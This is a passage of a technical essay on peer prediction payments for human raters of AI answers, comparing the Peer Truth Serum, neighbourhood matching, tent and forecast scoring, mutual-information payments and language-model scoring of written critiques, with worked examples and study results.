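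Wider bins make the exaggeration worse under the neighbourhood mechanism. The best report is still the one at which the bins just above and just below it pay equally. That report is about 9.1 when bins are one point wide, 9.3 when they are two points wide, and beyond 10 when they are four points wide. At these high scores, most ratings in a bin are near its lower edge. In the bin above 9, they are therefore close to 9, where the ratio is highest, while in the bin below they are further from 9. With bins two points wide, an honest report of 7 earns 1.54 on average and a report of 9.3 earns 1.86, or 21% more.

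In the Continuous Truth Serum's tent payment, the distance between two reports is the share of past ratings that fall between them. Richardson shows that if no single score carries extra weight, the best report has equal belief within a distance b above it and within a distance b below it. If that range extends past the end of the scale, the part beyond the end counts at the prior's rate.

With b = 0.2, a report of 7 is at quantile 0.84. The range below it covers scores from 5.7 to 7, and the rater expects the peer's rating to fall there with probability 28.1%. The range above it covers the top 16% of past ratings, where the rater expects the peer's rating with probability 28.2%. The upper range also extends 4.1 percentage points past the end of the scale, and adding these brings its total to 32.3%. The rater therefore gains by reporting a higher score. The two sides are equal at a report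 of about 7.36, where each totals 29.7%.

The table gives the best report for four impressions. It shows 10 where the calculated score is above 10, the top of the scale. The best reports for impressions below 5 mirror those for impressions above 5.

| Rater's impression | Payment for closeness | Peer Truth Serum, very small bins | Neighbourhood mechanism, bins two points wide | Tent, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
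| 6 | 5.5 | 7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |

The tent comes closest to making honest reports optimal. It rewards raters for reporting middling impressions as more extreme and extreme ones as less extreme, because a report near the end of the scale has more of its range beyond the end. The gain from misreporting is also small. Writing 7.36 instead of 7 raises the expected payment by only about 0.02, from 1.59 to 1.61, whereas writing 6 would lower it by 0.28.

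A narrower tent loses this advantage. The best report for an impression of 7 is about 7.8 with b = 0.1 and 8.3 with b = 0.05. Widening the tent helps only until b is near 0.35, where the best report reaches its minimum of about 7.2.

If ratings were less noisy, a rater's best report would be closer to their honest rating. With a correlation of 0.9 between raters, the best report would be 6.8 under a payment for closeness and 7.2 under the Peer Truth Serum with very small bins.

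### When every rater adjusts

If peers are not honest but also shade their reports, the rater has to forecast the shaded reports. If the payment rewards closeness and peers halve their distance from the mean, the rater will halve it again. With a mean of 5, a rater whose impression is 7 reports 7 at first, then 6, 5.5, 5.25 and so on, and in the limit every answer gets a 5.

Waggoner and Chen prove a general version of this result. When two players are each penalized by the squared distance between their reports, repeated best responses converge to the mean given their common knowledge. In this example, their only common knowledge is the prior, so the mean is 5. The best responses in the proof are steps in one player's reasoning, so a sufficiently thoughtful rater could arrive at 5 before submitting any ratings.

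Convergence to common knowledge isn't guaranteed for other questions. Waggoner and Chen give an example in which two players are asked to name the more likely of two outcomes but reason their way to always naming the less likely one, even when both are certain it is wrong.

The Peer Truth Serum instead pushes reports away from the mean. Suppose all raters stretch their distance from the mean by the same factor and the requester re-estimates R from the new reports. A rater who saw 7 then does best to report what a peer who saw 9 now reports, which is already further from the mean than 9. With very small bins and no limits on the scale, the rater's best report goes from 7 to 9, then 13, then 21 as this repeats.

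After the first adjustment on a 0 to 10 scale, everyone with an impression of at least 7.5 reports 10, and everyone with an impression of 2.5 or less reports 0. About a fifth of all reports are then either 0 or 10. Later adjustments depend on how the requester bins those clusters. Keeping the old R would be worse, because matches on the extreme scores would pay too much.

Even the tent's small distortion can build up. The distortion depends only on quantiles, so if the requester keeps R up to date, raters have the same incentive to distort their reports in every round. A rater who saw 6 would report 6.6, then about 7.2, then 7.4. Eventually, reports from everyone above the mean gather near 7.6, and reports from everyone below it near 2.4. This would probably happen slowly, because raters would need to notice very small differences in pay.

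If all raters stretch their scores equally, the order of the scores stays the same, so the stretch does little harm to a reward model that learns only which of two answers is better. It does harm when different scores become equal or when raters adjust by different amounts.

### A rater who thinks opinions simply vary

Now take a rater who is judging how funny a joke is. This rater sees their own score, say 7, as one draw from an unknown distribution of opinions about the joke, and doesn't believe the joke has a correct score.

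A Dirichlet process is a standard way to describe such a belief. It is a prior over entire distributions of opinion, defined by a best guess R and the number N of earlier opinions that guess is worth. For any division of the scale into bins, the rater acts as if they had already seen N × R(B) opinions in each bin B. Formally, the unknown shares of opinion in the bins follow a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as its parameters.

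Let s be the unknown share of opinions that fall in bin B. If the rater's own opinion falls there, Bayes' rule gives each possible value of s extra weight in proportion to s. The new expected share is therefore the prior average of s² divided by the prior average of s. Writing a for N × R(B), these averages are a(a + 1) / [N(N + 1)] and a/N. Dividing them gives

new probability of B = (N × R(B) + 1) / (N + 1).

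The same calculation gives N × R(D) / (N + 1) for any other bin D. The observation only adds 1 to the count in its own bin, however narrow that bin is, so all the added probability falls on exactly 7. Richardson and Faltings call this point-mass update the Empirical Update, and here its weight α is 1/(N + 1). It meets the Partition-Invariant condition, so a rater with this belief should report 7 under the neighbourhood mechanism.

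The contrast is clearest with N = 1, when half the rater's belief stays with R and half moves to 7. Two raters' opinions then have a correlation of 0.5, as before. The rater's forecast for a peer also has the same mean and variance as the forecast made by the rater who believes in a true quality.

| | Believes in a true quality | Believes opinions vary |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of the forecast | 6 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
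| Best report if paid by squared distance | 6 | 6 |
| Best report, neighbourhood bins two points wide | 9.3 | 7 |
| Expected payment there for writing 7 | 1.54 | 2.73 |
| Expected payment there for writing 9.3 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| Best report, tent with b = 0.2 | 7.4 | 7 |

Paying by squared distance leads to the same shading in both cases, because the best report depends only on the forecast's mean. Under the neighbourhood mechanism and the tent, the best report also depends on the forecast's shape.

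### Facts and taste

Both beliefs are reasonable, so the choice of payment depends on which one raters hold. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) shows that this dependence is unavoidable, because every payment based on ratings alone is truthful only for certain belief models. A belief model is what a rater expects of a peer after each possible impression.

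They describe exactly which sets of beliefs allow a truthful payment. They treat forecasts as points, and a payment rule gives each report a location and a weight. The rater's best report is the one with the smallest squared distance between its location and their forecast, minus its weight. The forecasts that lead to each report then form a region with straight boundaries and no dents, and together the regions make up a power diagram. A truthful payment exists if the forecasts that should lead to each report fill regions of this kind, but not if they fill the whole space in any other pattern.

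Raters don't need identical beliefs, as long as each rater's forecast falls in the region for their own impression. Under the Peer Truth Serum with very small bins, the rater who believes in a true quality has a forecast in the region for 9. A requester who knew the correlation could redraw the regions, for instance by scoring the forecast that each rating implies.

Asking raters for more information doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism without verification, whatever it asks for, can make honesty strictly best for every possible pattern of information. In their counterexample, one player is informed and the others learn nothing, so nobody else's report can confirm what the informed player saw.

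The assumption that each answer has a true quality seen with noise seems to fit ratings of factual accuracy better. A rater who finds an answer unusually accurate should suspect that they missed an error and expect a peer to score it lower. The assumption that opinions vary seems to fit ratings of humour, tone or literary style better. Someone who loves a short story need not think they have overrated it, and may take their reaction as a sign that other readers love it too.

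If that is right, neighbourhood matching suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. The requester has more alternatives for questions of fact, because it can check at least some of the answers.

Many labels don't divide so neatly. Suppose a medical answer contains one serious error that is easy to miss. Raters who spot it give about a 3, and the rest give about an 8. Even though the question is factual, a rater who spots the error should expect a peer's score to be near 3 or near 8, with little in between. Taste also has a common element, because most people find some of the same jokes unfunny.

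Asking raters to compare two answers avoids much of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues prove that paying raters for agreeing on order rewards honest ranking, and their proof covers Thurstone models, in which each item has a quality that raters see with noise. So the belief that leads a rater to misreport a score of 7 doesn't stop them from ranking honestly. They warn that the payment works less well when raters can coordinate on something besides quality.

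### How local real beliefs might be

Richardson defends the requirement that raters add belief only near their own score. He finds it hard to imagine a mechanism for arbitrary distributions that doesn't need something similar. The rater who believes in a true quality doesn't meet this requirement, but real raters may come closer.

A rater may think of their peers as belonging to camps. Suppose opinions within a camp have a standard deviation of only 0.5, while opinions overall still have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation within a camp is then 0.94. If the rater's impression doesn't help predict peers from other camps, the best report for an impression of 7 is 7.13 with very small bins. This holds even if the rater thinks few peers share their camp, because the other camps add the same amount to the expected payment whatever the rater reports.

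A rater may also be unsure whether the answer has a true quality at all. Suppose the rater gives some weight to the Dirichlet belief with N = 1 and the rest to a true quality seen with noise. With neighbourhood bins two points wide, honest reporting is best once the Dirichlet belief gets about a quarter of the weight. At that weight, the rater thinks there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that a peer will give exactly the same score because they share an opinion. If the rater expects a close score rather than an identical one, the best report is slightly above 7.

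A requester could look for evidence in existing ratings by taking all the answers that one rater scored 7 and counting how often other raters gave them each score. Dividing these frequencies by the overall frequency of each score gives the ratio that matters for the Peer Truth Serum. If the ratio peaks at 7, a rater whose beliefs match the data has reason to be honest. If it peaks at 8 or 9, raters who learn from experience will learn to exaggerate. The requester should do this separately for accuracy and taste, and should test several scores because the two beliefs differ little near the mean.

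Raters may not expect what past ratings suggest they should, so Frongillo and Witkowski propose collecting their expectations directly. The requester would use items with known labels, so that it knows what each rater should have seen, and ask each rater to forecast the peers' reports. It would then train a classifier to predict the rater's impression from the forecast, allowing only classifiers that form a power diagram, and convert the classifier into a payment rule. Choosing the boundaries with the widest margin around the collected forecasts would make the rule as robust as possible to raters whose beliefs differ somewhat from those in the sample.

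Known labels are easier to find for facts than for taste. For taste, the requester would have to trust ratings it had collected for a flat fee. It would also need the whole forecast, or at least the probabilities of several ranges of scores. A mean and a variance would not be enough, since both raters in the example would give a mean of 6 and a variance of 3.

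## Scoring a rating by how well it predicts a peer's rating

Under neighbourhood matching, a rater who thinks impressions are noisy readings of a true quality has reason to write 9.3 after forming an impression of 7. The requester can remove this incentive by turning a report of 7 into a forecast of the peer's rating and scoring that forecast against the peer's actual rating. Miller and colleagues scored reports of good and bad experiences this way and extended the method to continuous signals. The two ratings don't have to match, so a scale with 101 values is no harder to handle than one with two.

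### From a rating to a forecast

Suppose again that ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that two raters' impressions have a correlation of 0.5. The requester turns a report r into a normal distribution centred on 5 + 0.5(r − 5), with variance 3. It then pays the logarithm of the density that this forecast gave to the peer's actual rating, y:

score = constant − (y − centre)² / 6.

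The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the rater's expected score is highest when the requester computes the forecast that the rater believes. A rater who saw 7 expects peers to centre on 6, and only a report of 7 produces that forecast. Reporting r instead lowers the expected score by (r − 7)²/24, which is 0.04 for a report that is off by one point and 0.0004 for one that is off by a tenth of a point. A payment for closeness led the same rater to report 6 instead of 7, but here the requester makes that adjustment when computing the forecast.

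The requester can also subtract the logarithm of the density that the public prior gave to y. The rater can't influence this amount, so the best report stays the same. An honest rater then averages 0.144 per item, and one who always writes 5 without reading averages −0.023. Over 100 items, their totals are 14.4 ± 5.0 and −2.3 ± 2.4 (mean ± one standard deviation), so the careless rater would rarely earn more than the honest one. But a single payment can be as low as −6.1. A requester who can't charge raters for bad scores would have to add about 6.1 to every payment, far more than the 0.17 per item that a rater gains by reading.

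The best report depends only on the centre of the rater's forecast, not its shape. The earlier rater who thinks opinions simply vary also expects peers to average 6 after an impression of 7, so this rater should write 7 too.

### When the requester's numbers are wrong

A rater scores best by reporting whatever number leads the requester to centre the prediction of the peer's rating correctly. If the requester assumes the wrong mean or correlation, that number differs from the rater's honest rating.

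| Requester assumes | Centre of the forecast after a report of 7 | Best report for a rater who saw 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, correlation 0.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean 5, correlation 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 7 |
| Mean 5, correlation 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.25 |
| Mean 6, correlation 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

Estimating the correlation takes a fair amount of data. With 100 items scored by two raters, the estimate could easily fall from 0.35 to 0.65, which puts the best report between about 6.5 and 7.8. With 1,000 items, the range for the best report narrows to 6.8 to 7.2.

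The error grows if peers adjust their reports too. When the requester assumes 0.8, a 7 becomes 6.25, then about 5.8, then 5.5, and eventually everyone writes 5. Re-estimating the correlation from the new reports stops this drift, because shrinking every rating toward the mean by the same factor leaves the correlation at 0.5, but it doesn't reverse the earlier shrinking.

Uninformative equilibria also remain. If everyone writes 10, each rater earns 2.2 per item, about 15 times the average under honest rating, and nobody can gain by writing anything else.

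### Paying for mutual information

The honest rater's average of 0.144 is the mutual information between the two ratings, which measures how much knowing one improves a forecast of the other. It is the average, over pairs of honest ratings x and y of the same item, of

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

P(x, y) is the probability that two raters give x and y to the same item, and P(x) P(y) is the probability that they give these ratings to two unrelated items. On a continuous scale, densities replace probabilities. For normally distributed ratings with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is zero when ρ = 0 and about 0.51 when ρ = 0.8.

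*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong, 2016; later published jointly with Grant Schoenebeck) proposed paying raters the mutual information between their reports. The framework relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that garbling a signal can never increase its mutual information with another variable. Rounding an impression, adding noise to it or merging it with other impressions therefore can't add information about the peer's report.

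In the example, a rater who adds random noise with the same variance as the ratings cuts the mutual information from 0.144 to 0.067. If both raters instead report only whether their impression is above or below 5, it falls to 0.057. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment, by contrast, raters could earn more by merging neighbouring grades.

In their work on three raters, Schoenebeck and Yu point out that under any proper scoring rule, garbling your own report can't improve the forecast on average. With most of these rules, the payment might still rise if the peer garbles theirs, but the logarithmic score rules that out as well.

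Raters can still relabel their impressions without losing information. If everyone reports 10 minus their impression, the mutual information is unchanged, and a requester who has only the reports can't detect the swap. Raters are unlikely to reverse the scale, but they might all stretch or compress it, and this payment doesn't discourage that.

### Learning the model from the ratings

A requester who doesn't know how raters' impressions are related can estimate this from a batch of items. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a payment that does so for continuous ratings:

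1. The requester sets aside some items for learning. From the reports on them, it estimates the ratio J(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) for any two ratings.
2. From the remaining items, it picks one that both raters scored. It also takes the first rater's report on a second item and the peer's report on a third.
3. It pays 1 plus the logarithm of J for the two reports on the shared item, minus J for the two reports on unrelated items.

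With an accurate J, honest raters get an average score exactly equal to the mutual information. A group that always writes 10 no longer gains. In the example, J(10, 10) is about 9.3, so each member gets 1 + 2.2 − 9.3, or about −6. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that uninformative reports never score above zero on average, whatever J the requester has learned.

They give two ways to learn J. In the first, the requester estimates the distribution of pairs of ratings and calculates J from it. If the requester assumes a normal distribution, only the means, variances and correlation are needed. In the second, the requester trains a model to distinguish pairs of ratings of the same item from pairs of ratings of different items. This method needs no formula for the distribution. For written critiques, a language model could do the forecasting.

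An inaccurate learned function J can only lower the average score for honest reporting. No combination of reporting strategy and J can raise the average score above the mutual information between the honest ratings, so raters have no reason to mislead the learner. The guarantee is only approximate, because no method of estimating mutual information from a fixed number of items is right on average for every distribution, as Schoenebeck and Yu prove.

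For a simple family such as the normal distribution, the number of items doesn't have to grow with the number of points on the scale, unlike in the proof for correlated agreement. Schoenebeck and Yu's framework also includes a continuous version of correlated agreement, which treats two ratings as either a match or not instead of using the logarithm. In the example, a 7 would then match any peer rating above about 5.1, so raters would have less reason to be exact.

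The approach makes two assumptions that a rating job could easily break. The first is that the items are independent draws from a single distribution. A batch might mix code, which usually scores about 8, with poems, which usually score about 4. A rater who gave all the code an 8 and all the poems a 4 would then earn a positive average score without reading closely. The second assumption is that each rater applies the same rule to every item, which fails if a rater gets tired or more lenient during the job.

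Paying raters by comparing them in pairs also works badly if most of them are careless, since a careful rater would usually be paired with someone whose ratings are noise. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest predicting each rater's rating from all the other ratings of the item, or from an estimate of the item's true quality that leaves out that rater's own rating.

### When the requester doesn't know the prior

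In *Information Elicitation Mechanisms for Statistical Estimation*, Kong, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2020) consider a single item whose raters share a normally distributed prior that the requester doesn't know. They prove that no payment based on ratings alone can make honesty strictly best for every such prior. If forming an impression takes effort, honesty can't even be a weak equilibrium.

As with Ana and Ben, different combinations of prior and impression can lead to the same beliefs about peers. Here everyone on the same job shares a prior, but the requester doesn't know which one. Miller et al.'s method avoids this problem because the requester knows the prior.

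Kong and colleagues propose three mechanisms. Each mechanism either restricts the prior or asks some raters to predict their peers' average rating, which is much simpler than a full forecast.

| Mechanism | Each rater gives | Raters needed for one item | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | a rating | 4 or more | flat |
| Proxy Bayesian Truth Serum | a rating or a prediction | very many | any normal distribution |
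| Disagreement | a rating and a prediction | 6 or more | any normal distribution |

Under all three, honesty is a strict equilibrium. No other equilibrium has a higher total payment, and every uninformative one has a lower total.

The metric mechanism pays raters for being closer to a peer's rating than a competitor is. With a flat prior, raters have no expectations before they read, so they expect peers' ratings to centre on their own impression. The rater in the running example does have expectations, so she would write 6 instead of 7. The mechanism also fines a rater 100 for giving the same number as the competitor, to stop everyone from agreeing on one score. Honest raters would never incur this fine on a continuous scale. In the example, if they rate in steps of a tenth, they would match about 2% of the time and lose an average of 2 per item.

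In the proxy mechanism, half the raters can give ratings while the other half give predictions. The requester compares how spread out the two are. In the example, predictions vary half as much as ratings, which reveals how strongly raters pull their expectations toward the prior. A rating s then earns

−(s − a)²/2 + (s − p)²/3,

where a is the average rating and p is one peer's prediction. The first part rewards ratings close to the average and the second rewards ratings far from the prediction. A rater who saw 7 expects a to be 6 and p to be 5.5, and the expected total is highest at exactly 7. But the proof needs the number of raters to grow without limit, whereas an answer in a reward-model dataset may have only a few.

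The disagreement mechanism needs far fewer raters but is fragile. It draws a line through two raters' ratings and predictions, and penalises other raters whose rating and prediction don't fit that line. Suppose the two raters give ratings of 7 and 6.8 and expect average ratings of 6 and 5.9. If both round their predictions to 6, the line is flat, and an honest rater who gives a 3 and predicts an average of 4 is far from it and gets penalised.

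### A test on students' grades

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested several of these payments on peer grading, in which students score one another's work. They measured how well the payments tracked the accuracy of the grades each student gave, which they call measurement integrity. They also measured how much a student could gain by misreporting.

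Their simulated classes had 500 students, who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. Some students were harsher than others, and some took more care. Burrell and Schoenebeck ran 50 semesters for each course length from 1 to 15 assignments. They also used 10,857 real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, converted to the same scale. They compared:

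- a simple baseline, which pays more for grades closer to the average grade for the submission
- output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum
- Schoenebeck and Yu's payment, with J estimated from raw counts, in a mutual information version and three others
- versions of the baseline and of Schoenebeck and Yu's payment that use a normal model of grades and correct for each grader's harshness.

When everyone was honest, the two closeness payments tracked accuracy best. The rest of the top five, on both simulated and real data, were output agreement and two of the normal-model versions of Schoenebeck and Yu's payment, including the one based on mutual information. The versions that used raw counts did worse. With 11 possible grades, they had to estimate 121 combinations of two grades, and Burrell and Schoenebeck think scarce data explains many of their results.

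Even the best payment was only moderately good at identifying effort. In a separate simulation with 100 students and 10 assignments, ranking students by the closeness payment with the normal model typically put about 65% of pairs in the right order of effort, compared with the 50% expected from random payments.

The closeness payments were also easy to exploit. Burrell and Schoenebeck switched one simulated student from honest reporting to a strategy and recorded the change in the student's rank by payment. Hedging, or reporting a grade halfway between the overall average and one's own impression, reliably raised the student's rank. Under the normal-model payment based on mutual information, none of the six strategies they tried brought any real gain on average, however many other students used it. The Peer Truth Serum was also hard to exploit on the real grades, but its payments had tracked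 accuracy poorly in the simulations.

Burrell and Schoenebeck conclude that rewarding quality accurately trades off against resisting strategic reports. This is partly because they measure quality by squared distance from the true grade. In the running example, the average squared error is 2 for an honest rating and 1 for a hedged one, so a payment based perfectly on this measure would reward hedging over honesty.

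The study is good evidence that a simple statistical model can help when data are scarce, but it gave the model some advantages. For the real semesters, Burrell and Schoenebeck fitted the prior to the true grades, which a requester without an answer key wouldn't have. They also chose the strategies themselves, so the results don't show what students would do if their own grades depended on these payments. The payments they compared did not include neighbourhood matching, which Richardson and Faltings published a year later.

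### Demands on the rater and on the requester

With neighbourhood matching, the requester needs to know only how common each rating is, but the way raters update their beliefs must meet the self-predicting condition. Shnayder and Parkes's *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* studied three million grades from the online course platform edX and, according to Burrell and Schoenebeck, found that this condition is likely to fail in peer grading, especially when there are many possible grades.

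Forecast scoring allows raters' beliefs to take more varied shapes, but the requester has to know what each possible rating implies about a peer's rating, and this may differ from rater to rater. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* notes that some graders are consistently harsher than others and some are erratic. If the requester uses one model for everybody, a rater who scores everything a point lower than their peers does best to add the point back and write 7 for what they consider a 6. A separate model for each rater would make 6 the best report, but the requester would need enough ratings from each person to estimate their model. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* describes the modelling assumptions behind peer prediction as too restrictive for most practical peer-grading systems.

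A normal model can also fail where matching works. In the earlier example of a medical answer with a serious error that is easy to miss, suppose past ratings average 7, with half near 8 and 5% near 3. A rater who spots the error would rate the answer 3 and expects 40% of peers to do the same and the rest to rate it 8. The expected peer average is 6, so under a normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the rater's best report is 5 instead of the honest 3. The Peer Truth Serum, with one bin around 3 and another around 8, would pay an expected 0.4/0.05 = 8 for reporting 3 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for reporting 8. A more flexible model could fit this pattern, but only if the batch contained enough errors of this kind.

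## Written critiques and other free text

Neighbourhood matching could reward two raters who describe the same dosing error in a medical answer in different words, but it would need a way to measure the distance between their critiques. A trained model can provide one by converting each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each critique becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. The mechanism of Richardson and Faltings accepts reports made up of several numbers, so a requester could in principle divide this space into bins and pay raters whose critiques land in the same one.

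### Bins in a space with many axes

Suppose the axes are independent and the requester divides each one into five equally likely bins. Two critiques match only if they share a bin on every axis. For the table, suppose also that honest raters choose the same bin on any one axis twice as often as they would by chance, and that C is 1.

| Number of axes | Unrelated critiques match | Honest raters match | Payment for a match | Share of each axis a bin must cover to keep chance matches at 20% |
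|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 4 in 25 | 25 | 45% |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 98 | 3,125 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 9,500 | 9.8 million | 85% |

With ten axes, an honest rater could work for years without a match and would then be owed 9.8 million units for a single critique. Wider bins make matches more common, but each bin would have to cover 85% of every axis, so critiques with very different content would also match. Embeddings usually have hundreds of axes or more, and with 200, each bin would have to cover more than 99% of each one. Averaging over random offsets doesn't solve the problem either, because two critiques half a bin apart on each of ten axes would earn about a thousandth of the maximum.

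The axes of a real embedding overlap in what they measure, so real critiques would match more often than this. The requester could also keep only a few axes. But the requester needs to know how often critiques fall in each bin, and even with ten axes, 10,000 past critiques would fill at most 0.1% of the bins. Merging the empty bins, as Richardson and Faltings do, would mean merging nearly all of them.

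The proofs also depend on how a rater's beliefs change after reading an answer. A rater who has spotted the dosing error expects some peers to mention it, but has no idea which coordinates their sentences would get. The simplest update in the theory adds belief only at the rater's own vector, which means expecting a peer to write almost the same text. Smoother updates are subject to the conflict that Richardson and Faltings proved for reports with two or more scores. The theory doesn't describe how people's beliefs over embeddings change, so its guarantee has little support here.

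Closeness may also reflect the wrong things, such as wording, length or topic. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) tested BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the individual words in two texts. BERTScore had almost no correlation (−0.06) with an instructor's grades for students' reviews of project proposals. When the researchers replaced a human review of a scientific paper with one that a language model had written from the abstract alone, BERTScore rose by 0.84 standard deviations. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), BERTScore had a weak positive correlation with human ratings of summaries (0.25), but negative correlations on two sets of peer reviews. An embedding of the whole critique might do better than BERTScore's word-by-word comparison.

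Paying for plain closeness between vectors would also encourage the shading that affects numeric scores. A bland critique that names the topic and a few common complaints is probably closest to the average of what a rater expects peers to write.

### Asking whether two critiques share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, reward related meaning without measuring the distance between reports. They prompt a language model to classify whether two reports describe the same source, once for a pair on the same item and once for a pair on different items. The score is the first output minus the second, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. If the model outputs yes for 90% of the same-item pairs and 20% of the different-item pairs, the average score is 0.70. This is the Dasgupta-Ghosh payment with a language model used to determine whether reports agree.

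With an accurate language model, the average score measures a version of the mutual information between the reports, so garbling an impression can't raise it. This guarantee covers only strategies that start from the rater's own impression. Robertson and Koyejo note that it can fail if reports overlap in unhelpful ways. For example, if raters all copied the first line of the answer into their critiques, every real pair would be easy to recognise.

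The reports in the experiments came from AI systems. After the researchers rewrote reports to fool the scoring, their method still ranked a pair of faithful reports above a pair with one problematic report 70% to 77% of the time. Language models that judged quality directly did so 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking whether a critique matches an answer, yes or no, is a coarse test because once the match is clear, further detail does not raise the score. In 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, this method failed to lower the score in 15 of 37 cases where they had removed or corrupted information. A requester could make the question harder by taking the mismatched critique from another answer to the same prompt, so that the topic alone no longer identifies the matching pair.

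### Predicting a peer's critique

Miller and colleagues score a rating by how well it predicts a peer's rating, which requires a model of how the two are related. For text, a language model can supply one, because it can assign a probability to any passage given what came before. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, built two payments on this idea. In the first, the generative peer prediction mechanism, the language model reads the rater's critique and the score is

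log Pr(peer's critique | rater's critique).

As with numeric ratings, the requester can subtract the log-probability that the peer's critique had without this help, and the incentives stay the same. The score then measures how much more predictable the help made the peer's critique.

Suppose 5% of critiques of medical answers report a dosing error. When one critique reports such an error, a peer's critique of the same answer also reports it 40% of the time. If only this point is scored and the language model has the right probabilities, a rater who reports the error scores log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 if the peer reports it too and log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46 if the peer doesn't, for an average of 0.56. If the rater saw the error but leaves it out, the model's forecast that a peer will report it falls to about 3%, and the rater averages −0.17. Reporting the error therefore scores higher on average, even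 though most peers miss it, and the two raters can use entirely different words.

The guarantee needs the following assumptions:

- Raters share a prior, and their impressions of a given item are independent draws from one distribution.
- Any two different impressions lead to different beliefs about a peer's report.
- After each possible impression, the language model's forecast is within ε of the true distribution of the peer's report, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
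- Raters know that the forecasts are this accurate.

Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of effort. A careful reader gets the full impression X, a skimmer gets only a part of it, S, and someone who doesn't read gets nothing. If the peer is careful and honest and has the impression Y, a careful, honest rater scores on average

- at worst ε less than a careful rater who misreports
- at least I(X; Y | S) − ε more than a skimmer
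- at least I(X; Y) − ε more than someone who didn't read.

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the two impressions, and I(X; Y | S) is the part that careful reading adds beyond skimming. The proof uses the fact that, under the logarithmic score, no report can score higher on average than the true forecast, and that the language model's errors lower an honest rater's score by at most ε.

The requester then has to pay enough per point to cover the effort. Suppose careful reading costs a rater $4 worth of time and skimming costs $1, and careful reading earns 2 points more than skimming and 6 more than not reading. Covering the extra $3 for careful reading over skimming takes $3/2 = $1.50 per point, which also more than covers the $4 difference from not reading. At that rate, if ε is 1, a rater might still gain up to $1.50 per critique by skimming or misreporting.

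### Taking out what everyone can see

A critique can help predict its neighbour simply by describing the item. If one reviewer writes that a paper proposes a new training method, the words "loss function" become more likely in the next review, and a reader of the abstract could have written that much. The second mechanism, the generative synopsis peer prediction mechanism, therefore gives the language model a summary of the item as well:

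log Pr(peer's critique | rater's critique, summary).

The model can already predict whatever follows from the summary, so repeating it adds nothing to a grader's score. If skimmers learn exactly what the summary contains, they score no better than people who don't read at all, while the guaranteed advantage of careful reading over skimming stays the same. For chatbot answers, the summary could include the user's question and the answer's main claims. Shnayder and colleagues raised the problem of graders who agree about length instead of quality. The summary addresses this problem, but only for shortcuts that the requester has thought to include.

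Lu and colleagues estimate the probabilities in two ways. The first adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the peer's critique. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, and they used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Beforehand, another model rewrites both critiques in a standard format to remove personal style and summaries of the item.

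The second way works with any chatbot. The chatbot splits the peer's critique into separate judgments and rates from −3 to 3 how strongly the rater's critique contradicts or supports each one. The score is the sum of these ratings, which stand in for gains in log-probability, so a 3 means the judgment became about 20 times as likely. This version ignores anything in the rater's critique that the peer didn't address, so a rater who lists every complaint they can think of may gain points for the ones that happen to match and lose little for the rest.

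### Tests on existing reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the payments on existing reviews and paid no raters. They used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, and 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. In each test, they scored one review against another of the same item, then made the first review worse or replaced it and repeated the scoring.

The table gives the results for the first mechanism with token probabilities and rewritten reviews. The percentages follow from the reported averages and standard deviations if the changes in score are normally distributed, as the researchers found they roughly were.

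| Change to the review | Average drop, conference | Original scores higher | Average drop, Yelp | Original scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a review of another item | 20.8 | 84% | 5.0 | 68% |
| Delete every other sentence | 5.1 | 63% | 0.5 | 53% |
| Delete every other judgment | 8.9 | 80% | 0.4 | 53% |
| Replace it with a review by GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 70% | not tested | |
| Replace it with a review by GPT-4 | 2.9 | 56% | not tested | |

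All these drops are statistically significant. But on Yelp, a review with half its content removed scores almost as high as the original, so a rater would earn little more for writing the other half. Restaurant reviews are shorter and more varied than conference reviews, and many critiques of chatbot answers are probably about as short.

The text still carries much more usable information than the ratings that came with it. Swapping in a review of another paper lowered the text's score by a full standard deviation on the conference reviews, but lowered the same kind of score for the numerical ratings by only about a third of one.

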